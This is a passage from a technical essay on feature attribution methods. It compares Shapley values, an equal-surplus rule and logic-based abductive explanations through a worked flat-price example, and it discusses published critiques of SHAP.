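Joao Marques-Silva and co-authors argue that even exact Shapley values can be bad explanations. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes cases where SHAP gives no importance to critical features, and suggests that this casts doubt on thousands of papers that build on SHAP. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva find in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* that, for some models, the exact scores are misleading about which features have more influence.

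The standard of comparison comes from logic. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and that would lose this guarantee if any feature were dropped. A feature counts as irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no such set.

A variant of the house example shows how the two standards can conflict. Suppose a model predicts flat prices, in thousands. In one district, prices are regulated and every flat costs 210. Elsewhere, large flats cost 220 and small ones 180. Door colour has no effect. In the background data, half the flats are in the regulated district and half are large, independently of each other, so the average price is 205.

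Now take a large flat in the regulated district. Its location guarantees the price of 210, and its size is irrelevant. But the attributions are:

| | Location | Size | Door colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo effect | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| ES | 1.7 | 6.7 | −3.3 |
| ESENSC | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives no credit to location, which determines the price, and all the credit to size, which makes no difference to this flat's price. ES gives location a little credit but still ranks size well above it. ES also gives location a smaller attribution, in absolute value, than door colour, which the model ignores.

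If we leave door colour out, ES gives 0 to location and 5 to size, as the Shapley value does. Voting among several rules wouldn't help either, because with two features, four of the five rules in the Census Income study are identical. The fifth, the solidarity value, gives 1.25 to location and 3.75 to size.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant to explain something else: why the prediction is 210 when the average is 205. Knowing only that the flat is large, we would expect 215, so its size is a reason to expect an above-average price. Location raises the expected price from 205 to 210 when it is revealed first, and lowers it from 215 to 210 when revealed after size. These effects cancel, so location's Shapley value of zero is their correct average.

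That reply is right about the arithmetic, but the critics still have a point. People often take an attribution of zero to mean that a feature doesn't matter, and here it plainly does. Anyone who wants to know what would have to change for the price to change needs the logical explanation. Dividing a difference from the average among the features is a separate task, and the Shapley value is at least a consistent way to do it.

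### Whether the criticisms help the equal-surplus rule

The criticisms do weaken one argument against ES. If exact Shapley values can mislead, a large distance from them doesn't prove that an explanation is bad. But ES starts from the same coalition values, which cause the problem in the regulated district. A large flat is worth more than average when we know nothing about its location, so any rule that ranks features by their solo effects will put size first. According to *The Explanation Game*, some recent alternatives to Shapley values can also give unsatisfactory results.

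One possible remedy is to keep the rule and change the coalition values. Létoffé and colleagues note that recent alternatives to SHAP rely on abductive explanations. In a simple version, a coalition is worth 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the flat in the regulated district, both ES and the Shapley value then give location 1 and the other features 0, as the critics would want.

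However, ES fails on the next flat, a large one outside the regulated district. Only location and size together guarantee its price, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. No feature guarantees the price alone, so every solo effect is zero and ES gives 1/3 to each of the three features, including door colour. Few predictions of a realistic model will be guaranteed by a single feature. For all the others, ES would give every feature the same attribution, which would not explain the prediction.

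Such coalition values would also make ES slower, and speed is the reason for using it. To establish that a set of features guarantees a prediction, one has to show that no combination of values for the other features would change it. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) praises logic-based explanations for their rigour but lists the complexity of the automated reasoning as a drawback.

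Other critics object to the axioms. Il Idrissi and colleagues call their relevance to feature attribution debatable, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that axioms for attribution are often too restrictive. These objections may not help ES much. Its main fault is that it breaks the null-player axiom, which is perhaps the easiest of Shapley's four axioms to defend for explanations, since even readers who don't care about game theory will object when an unused feature gets credit.

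*FW-Shapley* (2025) calls the Shapley value suboptimal for feature attribution because it gives equal weight to every coalition size. One could instead give more weight to what a feature adds to small coalitions, or to large ones. Putting all the weight on the empty coalition leaves only the solo effects, which give null features nothing. The criticism therefore supports solo effects more than ES.

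Taimeskhanov and Garreau also point out that researchers turned to axioms because attribution methods are hard to test empirically. For ES, the most useful test would compare its attributions with the bare solo effects. Both rank the features identically, so the test would have to depend on the amounts. For example, one could show people either the ES attributions or the solo effects with the residual listed separately, then ask them which features the model uses and what it would predict if one feature changed.
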